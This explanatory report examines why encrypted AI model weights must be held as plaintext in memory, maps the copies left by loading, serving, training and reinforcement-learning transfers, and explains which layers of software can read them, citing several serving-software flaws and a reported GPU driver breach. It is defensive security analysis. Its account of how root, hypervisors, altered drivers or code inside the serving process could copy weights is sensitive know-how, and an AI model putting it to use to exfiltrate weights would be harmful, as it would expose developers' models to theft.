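# Model Weights in Memory: What Encryption at Rest and in Transit Leaves Exposed

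## Model weights and why they must be decrypted to be used

Model weights are the numbers a neural network learns during training. Together with the model's architecture, which fixes the order of the calculations, they are enough to run the model. AI companies keep the weights of their best models secret and can encrypt the weight files on disk and on the network. But ordinary chips cannot calculate with encrypted numbers, so a server must decrypt the weights before it trains or runs the model, and it keeps a readable copy in memory while it works. Anyone who can read that memory can copy the model without breaking any encryption.

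The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the bytes each one takes up, usually two and sometimes one or less. Llama-3-8B, a small model that Meta released openly, has about 8 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 16 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each. The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). One trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes (TB), which fits on a single commercial drive.

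To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power for inference (running the trained model), according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND. The weights condense everything that went into training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The architecture is a small piece of information that many employees know, and the thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That price assumes hardware with enough memory to hold the model. For example, 2 TB of weights fill 25 graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each. A company or a well-funded criminal group can rent that many, and none of the developer's restrictions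 or monitoring applies on rented machines.

### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption turns readable data (plaintext) into ciphertext, which looks random to anyone without the key. Encryption at rest covers stored data, and encryption in transit covers data moving over a network. Both are mature and add little overhead. Someone who steals an encrypted drive or taps an encrypted connection gets only ciphertext, provided the key is kept somewhere else.

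Data also has a third state, data in use, which is whatever a processor is working on and the copies in memory that feed it. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026) write in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, that cloud operators usually encrypt data at rest and in transit but decrypt it for processing. For model weights, processing means matrix multiplication, and a very small example shows why they must be decrypted first.

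Take a layer with four weights, arranged in a matrix with the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and an input of (4, 5). The layer multiplies each row by the input and adds up:

- 2 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 13
- 0 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 15

The output is (13, 15), which becomes the input of the next step. Llama-3-8B does the same for every token in each of its 32 layers, with matrices thousands of numbers wide.

Suppose the four weights are encrypted with AES, the standard cipher for stored data and network traffic. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so four weights of four bytes each fill exactly one block. The output is 16 bytes that look random. If those bytes, read back as numbers, form the rows (−71, 208) and (35, −116), a chip can still do the multiplication, but the result is (756, −440). No key turns that back into (13, 15), because AES can decrypt only the block it produced, and the multiplication has turned that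 block into different numbers. The ciphertext also keeps no arithmetic relation to the weights. Doubling a weight does not double its encrypted form, and changing a single bit of the input block changes about half the output bits. Cryptographers designed AES this way because any relation that survived encryption would help an attacker. This is why Pattern Labs and Anthropic state that inference operations need direct access to the values of the weights.

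### Homomorphic encryption

Some ciphers do preserve arithmetic. Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply numbers while they stay encrypted, so that only the holder of the key can read the result. Most current work applying it to language models uses a scheme called CKKS, and a simplified version of CKKS works with the same example.

Suppose the user's secret key is 7 and all arithmetic keeps only the last three digits. To encrypt a number m, the user picks a random number a and sends the pair (a, m − 7a). With a = 123, the input 4 becomes (123, 143), and with a = 50, the input 5 becomes (50, 655). The server has the weights 2 and 1, but it has no key and never receives the unencrypted inputs. It doubles the first pair and adds the second, which gives (296, 941). The user computes 7 × 296 + 941 = 3013 and keeps the last three digits to get 13, which equals 2 × 4 + 1 × 5.

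This toy scheme is easy to break, since anyone who knows the number behind a single pair can solve for the key. Real CKKS adds a small random error to every ciphertext and replaces the single numbers with polynomials that typically have 65,536 coefficients. These protections limit how many successive multiplications a ciphertext can go through before the server must refresh it with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. CKKS also supports only addition and multiplication, so engineers must approximate every other operation in a language model, such as square roots and exponentials, with polynomials or repeated steps.

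In the toy example, the server held the weights 2 and 1 in plaintext, and the published systems work the same way. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* that their server holds plaintext weights, which they do not try to protect. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) and *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) aim to keep the weights secret from the user, but the server still hosts them. These designs protect the user's prompt from a thief with access to the server's memory, but they give the weights no added protection.

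A developer could in principle encrypt the weights as well. Multiplying a weight by an intermediate value would then mean multiplying two ciphertexts, which *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes as requiring much more computation than multiplying a ciphertext by a plaintext. Somebody outside the server would also have to hold the key and decrypt each answer. The published timings are for unencrypted weights, so they understate how long the computation would take with encrypted ones.

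Those timings have improved quickly for reading a prompt, which a model can do many tokens at a time. According to Park and colleagues, the best system in 2025 needed 295 seconds to process 128 encrypted tokens with Llama-3-8B on eight of NVIDIA's H100 data-center processors. By November 2026, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had reduced the time for a comparable job to 25.3 seconds on eight H100s and 94.5 seconds on one. Two months earlier, Fan and colleagues had needed 366.4 seconds on one H100.

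Writing an answer is slower, because the model produces it one token at a time. The lowest figure is 33 seconds per output token, which Park and colleagues measured for Llama-2-7B on eight RTX 4090 consumer cards, with only the last 128 tokens of the prompt encrypted. At that rate, a 300-word answer of about 400 tokens takes more than three and a half hours. For Llama-3-8B on one A100, an older data-center processor, Yu and colleagues report less than 100 seconds per token with Cachemir. The ROSETTA team rebuilt Cachemir in its own software and measured 8.16 minutes on the same type of processor, about five times as long. ROSETTA itself took 5.18 minutes. The two papers share three authors, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the gap. Most of it probably comes from differences in software and settings, which suggests that any single number in this field is only a rough guide.

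When an ordinary processor serves one user, its speed depends mostly on how fast it can read the weights, which it does once per token. An A100 reads about 2 TB per second, so reading the 16 GB of Llama-3-8B takes roughly 8 milliseconds per token. Compared with that estimate, encrypted generation is roughly 12,000 to 40,000 times slower.

Even these figures leave out the step of choosing the next token under encryption and feeding it back into the encrypted computation. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) points out that Cachemir and two similar systems do not do this. Running the whole loop under encryption took 4,668.5 seconds per token on one H100 before optimization, using GPT-2 small, a model with about 124 million parameters. Letting the user's computer choose the token saved only 2.2 percent of the server's time and required the user to stay online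 for 4.72 hours to get 16 tokens.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that homomorphic encryption was not mature enough for inference at the scale and speed that AI services need. Prompt processing has become about ten times faster since then, but the conclusion still holds for models with a hundred times as many parameters as Llama-3-8B.

### Secure multiparty computation

Secure multiparty computation instead splits the secret among several computers. The weight matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) is the sum of a matrix with rows (7, −4) and (−5, 9) and a matrix with rows (−5, 5) and (5, −6). Each of two servers gets one of these matrices. For the input (4, 5), one server computes (8, 25) and the other computes (5, −10), and the two results add up to (13, 15). In a real protocol, the owner draws the pieces at random from a very large range, so that one piece alone reveals nothing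 about the weights.

Addition is easy in this setting, but the machines must exchange messages to multiply two numbers that are both split or to apply a function such as an exponential. A language model needs a great many of both operations. Park and colleagues name two drawbacks of using these methods for language models. The methods require many rounds of communication with the user during the computation, and they assume that the computing parties do not collude. Timings vary with the network. For example, *FESC* (2026) cites a paper on a system called PUMA whose title includes "Secure inference of LLaMA-7B in five minutes".

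Multiparty computation can protect weights in use if the owner splits them among servers under separate control. No single server's memory then contains the model, so a thief has to break into several servers. Many designs instead use one server, which has the weights, and one user, who has the prompt. These designs hide the model from the user, but the server keeps it in plaintext, much as with homomorphic encryption.

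For large models, the practical alternative is a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area whose memory the rest of the server's software cannot read. NVIDIA reports that its version runs at up to 98 percent of normal speed. It can be that fast because the chip still decrypts the weights and computes on plaintext, and the hardware only restricts who else can read them.

### The parts of an AI server

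An AI server consists of a host and the accelerators attached to it. The host is the main processor (CPU) with its memory (RAM) and operating system. The accelerators are usually graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out thousands of multiplications at once. Each GPU has its own memory, which is high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on data-center models and a cheaper type called GDDR on many others. A PCI Express (PCIe) link connects each GPU to the host, and faster links such as NVIDIA's NVLink often connect the GPUs to one another.

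Plaintext weights stay in GPU memory because the GPU can read them much faster from there than from the host. You et al. list 3.35 TB per second for the memory of an H100 and 63 GB per second for a current PCIe link. At those speeds, a GPU can read 16 GB of weights from its own memory in about 5 milliseconds, while transferring them from the host would take about a quarter of a second. The GPU needs the weights again for every token, so operators load them once and leave them in its memory for as long as the model is in service.

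Several layers of software and hardware control access to memory. The operating system separates the memory of different programs, but its administrator account, root, can normally read all of it. In a cloud data center, a hypervisor often sits below the operating system. It runs several virtual machines on one server and can normally read the memory of each. Devices can also use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write memory without the processor copying the data. A hardware unit called the IOMMU limits the addresses each device can reach through DMA.

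A few more terms have fixed meanings in this field:

- A *memory dump* is a copy of the contents of memory, whether a person or an automatic mechanism makes it.
- A *model checkpoint* is a saved file of a model's weights, sometimes with its training state. A *process checkpoint* is a saved image of a running program, including its memory, from which an operator can restart it.
- A *shard* is the part of the weights that one device or server holds, and a *replica* is a complete copy of the model.
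- *Confidential computing* means running a workload inside a trusted execution environment that has passed attestation. *Attestation* is signed evidence from the hardware about which code and configuration are running.
- An *egress limit* caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time.

### Attackers and security levels

Whether an exposed copy matters depends on who is trying to reach it. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five cumulative security levels, SL1 to SL5, each as the protection that would likely stop the corresponding class.

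| Attacker class | Typical attackers | Level that likely stops most of them | Examples of what the level adds for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, untargeted mass attacks | SL1 | Best-effort encryption of the weights, access control |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | SL2 | Keys in a key management system, encryption in transit |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Central storage, software interfaces that make copying harder |
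| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, in standard operations | SL4 | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output rate |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | SL5 | Storage on a completely isolated network |

OC3 groups insiders with outside criminals because defending robustly against either takes a similar investment. OC5 corresponds to roughly a thousand specialists with years to work and up to $1 billion for a single operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and its experts disagreed widely about what SL4 and SL5 require. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. But they agreed almost unanimously that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for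 production use at the time. The scale still places confidential computing at SL4, two levels above encryption in transit.

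## Where readable copies of the weights sit during loading, serving and training

Loading a model turns one encrypted file into several plaintext copies in different parts of the server, and some of them stay there for weeks after they are no longer needed. For example, a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of the openly released DeepSeek-V3, takes up 671 GB at one byte per parameter. A server with eight GPUs of 141 GB each has 1,128 GB of GPU memory, so the model fits and leaves 457 GB, mostly for the intermediate results of users' requests. In this example, the server also has 2 TB of RAM, keeps the encrypted weights on its own solid-state drives and restarts once a month.

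### From the encrypted file to the GPU

Suppose first that the operating system handles decryption, as Linux can for a whole drive or for individual directories. When the serving program reads part of the weight file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) reads the ciphertext from the drive, decrypts it and puts the plaintext in the file cache, an area of RAM that holds recently read files in case a program needs them again. The plaintext stays there until the kernel needs the memory for something else, which may not happen before the next restart on a server with RAM to spare.

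Once someone has added the encryption key, only ordinary access controls such as file permissions keep other users of the system from reading the file, according to *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)* in the Linux kernel documentation. The protection then depends on the kernel working correctly rather than on encryption. When the kernel drops a decrypted file from the cache, it frees the memory without wiping it, so parts of the plaintext may be recoverable even after the key is gone. Linux clears memory before giving it to another program, so ordinary programs can't find these remains, but someone who can read all of RAM still could. An optional setting makes the kernel clear memory as soon as it frees it, but this slows the system down, and the documentation calls it a partial solution.

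Many serving programs keep weights in the safetensors format, which they can memory-map. The file then appears as part of the program's own memory, and the kernel fetches each piece from the drive when the program first accesses it. *DeepServe* (2025), a paper on a cloud serving platform, describes how each process uses memory mapping to load only its own part of the model. With an ordinary read, the kernel copies the data from its file cache into the program's private memory, so the same plaintext is in RAM twice. Mapping avoids the second copy because the program reads the file cache directly.

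The serving program can also decrypt the weights itself. OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models, has no built-in decryption, and developers who follow its guide decrypt the model into a temporary block of memory and load it from there. The file cache then contains only ciphertext, but the weights are readable in the temporary block. The guide's sample code decrypts all the weights at once and does not erase the block afterwards.

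From RAM, the weights go to the GPU. The operating system can move ordinary program memory around, so the GPU driver usually first copies the data into a staging buffer with a fixed address, and the GPU fetches it from there by DMA. In the traditional procedure that *InstantInfer* (2026) aims to replace, the server does this one tensor (a block of numbers, such as a weight matrix) at a time. *Speeding up Model Loading with fastsafetensors* (2025) explains that if several GPUs share the model, the standard safetensors library also requires the program to slice the tensors in RAM before copying them. These pieces are small and each one overwrites the last, but nothing overwrites the final piece until a program uses that memory again.

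On an ordinary server, the weights then cross the PCIe link unencrypted. The link doesn't store data, so the weights are exposed there only during the transfer.

### GPU memory, caches and registers

The copy in GPU memory lasts for the whole deployment. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that serving programs place the weights in large unbroken regions, in a predictable order, because that is fastest. The bytes in memory may differ from those in the file, because many servers convert the weights to a lower precision while loading or rearrange them to suit the GPU. A thief would have to undo the rearrangement.

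To multiply by a matrix, the GPU copies small blocks of it into on-chip caches and then into registers, the storage next to the arithmetic units. An H200, a data-center GPU with 141 GB of memory, has a main cache of 50 MB and roughly 70 MB of smaller caches and registers. Together, these can hold less than 0.2 percent of the GPU's share of the example model. The GPU can read from its memory at 4.8 TB per second, fast enough to replace the main cache's contents in about 10 microseconds. An attacker who can read the caches gains little over one who can read the GPU memory.

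The driver normally frees the GPU memory holding the weights when the serving program exits, but how long the old contents remain after that depends on the driver and the hardware. Operators also have a commercial reason to keep this copy longer. *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026), from LMSYS, the group behind the serving program SGLang, reports that starting a trillion-parameter model on eight GPUs took about 527 seconds, including 495 to load the weights from solid-state drives. LMSYS reduced the loading time to under a second by using a separate process to keep the weights in GPU memory while the serving program restarts. The memory is freed only when both have exited, so stopping the serving program no longer removes the weights.

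### The copies in the example

LMSYS's measured loading times for two models correspond to speeds of about 0.7 to 2.5 GB per second. At those speeds, the 671 GB model takes roughly 5 to 15 minutes to load. The table is also based on one 1 GB staging buffer per GPU and a weight file split into 160 parts of about 4.2 GB, similar to the 161 parts of LMSYS's largest model.

| Plaintext copy | Created by | Size | How long it lasts | What ends it |
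|---|---|---|---|---|
| File cache in RAM, if the operating system decrypts | Kernel | 671 GB | Up to a month | The kernel reuses the memory, or the server restarts |
| Temporary block in RAM, if the serving program decrypts | Serving program | 4.2 GB if it loads part by part, otherwise 671 GB | Seconds per part, or up to 15 minutes | The program erases it, or the kernel reuses the memory |
| Staging buffers in RAM | GPU driver or serving program | 8 GB | 3 to 11 seconds per piece | The next piece; for the last one, reuse of the memory |
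| GPU memory | Serving program | 671 GB (84 GB per GPU) | A month | The program exits and the driver clears or reuses the memory, or the power goes off |
| GPU caches and registers | GPU | About 1 GB | Microseconds while the model is working | The next block of data |

If the operating system decrypts the weights, the server therefore holds two complete plaintext copies for most of the month, 1,342 GB in all, but needs only the one in GPU memory. With 512 GB of RAM, the cache could not hold the whole model, but it could still hold most of it.

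An operator can tell the kernel to empty the cache after loading, but restarts are then slower because the program has to read the files from the drive again. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) measured how long vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, takes to start when the files are already in the cache. Loading time grew in proportion to model size, and a 16-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter took nearly five seconds to load on one GPU. If each GPU in the example loaded its 84 GB at that rate, loading the weights during a restart would take about 13 seconds instead of 5 to 15 minutes.

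### Direct transfer from storage to the GPU

A server can avoid the copies in RAM. NVIDIA's *Overview Guide* to GPUDirect Storage describes how a drive or network card writes by DMA straight into GPU memory, bypassing the file cache and the staging buffer. In the example, this would leave one lasting plaintext copy instead of two.

Direct transfer works only if the main processor does not have to touch the data on the way, and software decryption requires the processor to do so. A second guide from NVIDIA lists encryption on the receiving server among the cases where data must go through system memory. AMD's *Limitations* page for its equivalent, hipFile, lists dm-crypt, the standard Linux system for encrypting drives, as forcing data onto the ordinary path. IBM does not support direct transfer for encrypted files in its Spectrum Scale file system. In these systems, encrypting the weights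 at rest puts a plaintext copy in RAM that direct transfer would have avoided.

There are two ways around the conflict. A self-encrypting drive decrypts the data before sending it, so the data can go directly to the GPU. Alternatively, the server can send ciphertext to the GPU and decrypt it there. NVIDIA's requirements allow this, since they rule out processing on the main processor but not on the GPU. The decryption key is then in GPU memory along with the weights.

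Direct transfer is a performance feature, and an operator who relies on it for security has to check that transfers are actually direct. NVIDIA's software can switch to a path through RAM when a driver is missing or the file system is unsuitable, and it handles badly aligned or very small transfers in the background. On some routes it uses a staging buffer in another GPU's memory.

### Idle and preloaded models

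A model that nobody is using can still be in memory as plaintext. vLLM's *Sleep Mode* describes two settings for idle models. The milder one moves the weights from GPU memory to RAM so that another model can use the GPU. In the example, this moves 671 GB into RAM, where the file cache may already contain a copy of the same size. The deeper setting discards the weights, which means it releases the memory without necessarily erasing it. For one DeepSeek model on four GPUs, this setting frees 80 GiB per GPU and keeps only 2.35 GiB per GPU in RAM.

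Other systems keep weights in GPU memory after the last request or load them before the first. *Tangram* (2025) keeps the parameters of inactive models in GPU memory in case someone requests them again. The platform in *DeepServe* predicts which models will soon need more capacity and loads them into the file cache. It can also copy weights from an accelerator that is already running the model. WarmServe, summarized in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026), predicts which models will be needed and loads them onto idle GPUs. With such systems, more servers hold plaintext weights than are answering requests, so an operator who counts only the active servers will underestimate how many need protection.

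### Training

Training needs far more memory per parameter than serving, and some of that memory holds extra copies of the weights. At each step, the trainer calculates a gradient for every weight, which measures how the model's error would change if that weight changed slightly. An optimizer, usually Adam, then adjusts the weights. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square.

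Most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers, which are fast but too coarse for small adjustments. In the common BF16 format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. Adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 gives 1.001, which rounds back to 1, so a thousand such adjustments would change nothing. The trainer therefore also keeps full-precision master weights of 32 bits each. It applies the adjustments to these, which after a thousand steps have correctly moved from 1 to 2, and rounds them to get the working weights for the next step. Per parameter, this adds up as follows:

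- working weights: 2 bytes
- gradient: 2 bytes
- master weights: 4 bytes
- Adam's average of the gradient: 4 bytes
- Adam's average of the squared gradient: 4 bytes

The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 10.7 TB for 671 billion parameters. That fills the GPU memory of almost ten servers like the one in the example, not counting intermediate results. Memory holds two copies of the weights, 1.34 TB of working weights and 2.68 TB of master weights, and either copy is enough to run the model. A thief could round the master weights to one or two bytes each before taking them. The other 10 bytes per parameter are useful only for continuing the training.

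Actual systems vary around this figure. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's training software, training with 8-bit arithmetic conventionally keeps copies of the weights at 32, 16 and 8 bits. Together these take 7 bytes per parameter. A newer method in the same paper drops the 16-bit copy, and storing Adam's averages at 16 bits halves their size.

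According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the developers trained the model with most multiplications at 8 bits and kept the master weights, gradients and optimizer data at higher precision, spread over many GPUs. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models, describes how they also kept a moving average of the weights in the host's RAM. This average is itself a usable model stored outside GPU memory, and at two bytes per parameter it takes up another 1.34 TB.

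Saving a model checkpoint adds another copy of the weights. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, write that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so a training run needs frequent checkpoints to restart from. Writing terabytes to storage is slow and would keep the GPUs waiting, so many trainers copy the data to RAM, resume training and let a background process write the file.

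A checkpoint with the master weights and both of Adam's averages takes 12 bytes per parameter. For the example model, that is 8.1 TB, or about 805 GB of RAM on each of ten servers. If each server writes 10 GB per second, the copy needs to stay in RAM for about 80 seconds. A trainer that saves every 30 minutes and erases the copy afterwards has it in RAM about 4 percent of the time. Keeping the same buffers for the next checkpoint is convenient, but it leaves the previous copy in RAM until the next save. Encryption at rest doesn't protect these copies because it covers only what reaches the drive. Crashes and machine snapshots can write further copies of memory to disk.

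### Weight transfer in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, the trainer scores them, and the scores guide the next update to the weights. Developers usually generate answers and train the model on separate GPUs with different software, so they must repeatedly send the new weights to the GPUs that generate answers, often after every training step.

Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026), in *WeightBridge*, tested weight transfers with models from 31.9 GB to 2.05 TB. The largest, Kimi K2, has about a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each. It ran on 64 servers with eight GPUs each. Half of the servers trained the model, and the other half ran eight complete replicas, which together contained 16.4 TB of plaintext weights. In one production system, GPUs spent up to 27 percent of the total time waiting for weight transfers.

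Engineers have sped up the transfers to reduce these delays. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports that 256 training GPUs updated the weights on 128 inference GPUs in 1.3 seconds for models the size of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Existing software took tens to hundreds of seconds. *LlamaRL* (2025) reports transferring several terabytes of weights across thousands of GPUs in about 2 seconds.

The systems differ in where they leave copies. The *fabric-lib* software writes directly into the memory of the receiving GPUs, and the inference servers take no active part in the transfer. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes a path from GPU to GPU, without a copy in host memory or remote storage. *Laminar* (2025) instead sends the weights through relay processes that keep them in host RAM, so that each inference server can fetch them when it is ready. Jiang and colleagues' system lets developers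 stage the weights in RAM on the sending side, the receiving side, both or neither. Staging lets the GPUs continue working during the transfer, but, as with checkpoints, the faster schedule requires an additional plaintext copy.

If the trainer of the 671 GB model updates eight replicas every five minutes, it sends 5.4 TB per update, or about 1,500 TB per day. A complete copy of the weights would then cross the network hundreds of times a day, so a security monitor inside the cluster could not treat such a transfer as a sign of theft.

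Newer software reduces this traffic by sending only the weights that have changed. In *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), this made each update 32 to 54 times smaller, and up to about 100 times smaller with compression. Someone who intercepts one update gets only a small part of the model, but every replica still holds the complete weights in memory.

Jain and colleagues consider weights less exposed in training than in serving, because during training the weights change constantly and stay within a few tightly managed clusters. Keeping them in a few clusters does reduce exposure, but constant change probably gives little protection during reinforcement learning. Updates 1/32 the size of the model suggest that only a few percent of the weights change at each step. A thief who copies the memory over several steps would get a mixture of nearly identical versions, which would probably work about as well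 as any one of them.

### The decryption key as a second secret

The server also needs the key to decrypt the weight file, so the key is in memory at some point. A key for AES-256, the strongest standard form of AES, is 32 bytes long, and the example model's 671 GB of weights are 21 billion times larger. A thief who can move 1 MB per second out of the data center unnoticed needs nearly eight days to take the weights, but well under a millisecond to take the key.

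A thief who has the key also needs the ciphertext, which is as large as the model, but can take it at another time and from another place, such as a backup, a storage system in another building or a discarded drive. Operators may guard such copies less carefully because they are encrypted. Changing the key later does not help if the thief already has a copy encrypted with the old key.

How long the key stays in memory depends on which software decrypts the weights. If the operating system does, it keeps the key for as long as the drive or directory is unlocked, which in the example is the whole month. According to the Linux kernel documentation, an attacker who can read all of the kernel's memory during that time can obtain every key in use. An administrator can remove the main key after the weights are loaded, but this does not erase the separate keys of files that are still open, copies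 of the key in other programs or the plaintext in freed memory.

A serving program that decrypts the weights itself needs the key only during loading, which takes 5 to 15 minutes. It can then erase the key and request it again from a key management system at the next restart. The key is absent from memory for more than 99.9 percent of the month, but the weights remain in GPU memory throughout.

Some processors also support hardware-wrapped keys, which keep the usable form of the key out of the kernel's memory. An attacker with root access can still read the decrypted files while the server is running, but cannot steal a file key that works after the server is powered off, so they have to copy the 671 GB of weights before then.

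## Who can read that memory through software

Software can read only the memory that its page tables map, so access to the weights depends on who controls those tables. Disk encryption doesn't affect this, because the weights in memory are plaintext.

A program uses virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones in units called pages, usually 4 KB each. The program's page table lists where each of its pages is in physical memory. Suppose the serving program keeps some weights in its page 100, which its table maps to physical page 7,000. Another program's table maps page 100 to physical page 52. That program cannot read physical page 7,000, because none of its table entries map to that page and only the kernel can add one that does. If the kernel did add one, the program could read the same plaintext as the serving program.

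On a server with virtual machines, the hypervisor controls a table for each virtual machine, the kernel controls one for each program, and the GPU driver controls one for each program that uses the GPU.

### The hypervisor

A virtual machine's kernel manages what looks like physical memory, but the hypervisor uses its own table to translate those addresses again. Weights on the virtual machine's page 7,000 might be on the server's page 910,000. The hypervisor can link one of its own pages to page 910,000 and read the weights, and software inside the virtual machine normally cannot detect it. On an ordinary server, no rule forbids this. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the AI company's protected hosting service, states that the infrastructure provider can read anything in host memory unless the server uses confidential computing.

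A customer might encrypt the drive inside the virtual machine and keep the key from the cloud provider. That helps only until the machine unlocks the drive, because the hypervisor can then read the key and the file cache in the machine's memory. The hypervisor can also change that memory, so it can alter the GPU driver or the serving program to copy the weights from GPU memory into RAM.

The provider's administrators can read this memory through software, and so can anyone who takes over their accounts. Other customers should not be able to, but security flaws sometimes make it possible. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports a flaw that let a virtual machine read host memory in the live sandboxes of Vercel, a cloud company. Running code on the host worked only in lab tests, but reading memory would be enough to steal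 weights if they were in the part the flaw exposed.

### Root and the debugger permission

Debuggers are an intended exception to the separation between programs. A developer looking for an error needs to see inside a running program, so Linux lets one program read and change another's memory. An ordinary program can do this only to programs running under the same user account, and a program can opt out. Root can do it to any program, and an administrator can also grant the debugging privilege without granting full root access.

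Suppose the serving program for the 671 GB model and a small log-collecting tool run under the same account. An attacker who takes over the log tool may then be able to read the serving program's RAM without being root. Some Linux distributions, including Ubuntu, block this by default by letting a program debug only the programs it started. Even with this block, if the account can read the weight file and the operating system handles decryption, the log tool can open the file and receive plaintext, as can root.

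If the serving program decrypts the weights itself, root has to take them (or the key) from memory instead. The debugger permission covers the program's RAM, including any temporary block of decrypted weights, but not GPU memory, which has its own addresses and holds the lasting copy. Root can still reach that copy by replacing the GPU driver or by using the debugger permission to change what the serving program does.

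Many operators run serving programs in containers, which package a program with its files but share the host's kernel. Root inside a container normally has fewer powers than root on the host and sees only the container's own programs and files. This separation holds only if the kernel and the software that sets up the container work correctly.

### The GPU driver

A GPU has its own virtual addresses, and its page tables are in GPU memory. The driver's kernel component on the host writes these tables, so it can give any program access to any part of GPU memory. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) modified NVIDIA's open-source driver to dump the GPU's entire physical memory while studying how the company arranges page tables. Someone with root on the host could install a driver like that.

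An attacker may also gain root by exploiting a flaw in the GPU driver, which runs with the kernel's privileges. Every program that uses the GPU has to call the driver, even from inside a container, so attackers have many chances to try. On September 30, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws in its GPU software. According to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report, 98 of them were in the GPU driver, with 63 rated high in severity and 35 medium. Possible effects included code execution, higher privileges and information leaks. NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU among virtual machines had at least one critical flaw.

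An attacker apparently used a flaw of this kind against NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. The company disclosed on December 6, 2026 that the attacker had got in through an NVIDIA driver flaw. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* reports that the attacker reached a container, that malicious code later turned up on some hypervisors, and that some customers' virtual servers communicated with outside addresses. TMTPost's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞*, a Chinese news report, dates the first attempt to November 29. NHN Cloud had not confirmed any leak of personal information or named the driver version or the flaw. It is unknown whether the attacker copied any model, but code running on a hypervisor can normally read the memory of every virtual machine on that server.

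### The serving process

The serving process has to read the weights, so the access rules already allow it to. Its page table maps any weights in RAM, its GPU page table maps the weights in GPU memory, and its user account can usually open the weight file. These permissions apply to the whole process, so an attacker's code running inside it uses the same page tables and needs neither root nor the debugger permission. That code can also call the functions the program uses to copy data between the GPU and RAM.

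Each GPU in the example holds 84 GB of weights, which a PCIe link can copy to RAM in about 1.3 seconds at 63 GB per second. Getting 671 GB out of the data center unnoticed would take far longer.

When serving programs split a model across GPUs, they often run a separate process for each GPU, and code inside one process can directly reach only that GPU's shard. This is a weak obstacle because the processes usually run under the same account, so the attacker may be able to read the complete weight file or use the debugger permission on the other processes.

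Running the serving program without root privileges helps protect the rest of the server, but it doesn't protect the weights from code inside the process. That code includes the serving engine, dozens of software libraries, image and video decoders, and sometimes extra code that comes with a model. One exploitable flaw in any of these can be enough to expose the weights.

### Flaws in serving and container software

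Researchers found several such flaws in 2025 and 2026:

| Software and flaw | Published | Affected versions | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | Up to 1.17.7 | A way to get the host to run a malicious container | Root on the host | 1.17.8 |
| NVIDIA Triton, CVE-2025-23319 and two others | August 2025 | Before 25.07 | Network access, no login | Control of the serving program | 25.07 |
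| vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 | February 2026 | 0.8.3 to before 0.14.1 | Network access to a server with a video model | Code execution on the server | 0.14.1 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-27893 | 2026 | 0.10.1 to before 0.18.0 | An operator who loads a malicious model | Code execution on the server | 0.18.0 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-41523 | June 2026 | Before 0.22.0 | An operator who loads a malicious model | Code execution on the server | 0.22.0 |
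| llama.cpp, CVE-2026-137567 | November 2026 | Builds b11450 to b12657 | Network access to an optional component | Code execution on the server | b12658 |

The Container Toolkit connects containers to the host's GPU driver. Whenever a container starts, the toolkit runs a setup program with high privileges on the host. The security company Wiz discovered that a malicious container could pass this program settings that made it load the attacker's code, and described the flaw in its report *NVIDIAScape*. On a server shared by several customers, the attacker could then reach all of their models. Wiz proved root access by writing a file on the host but did not demonstrate stealing a model.

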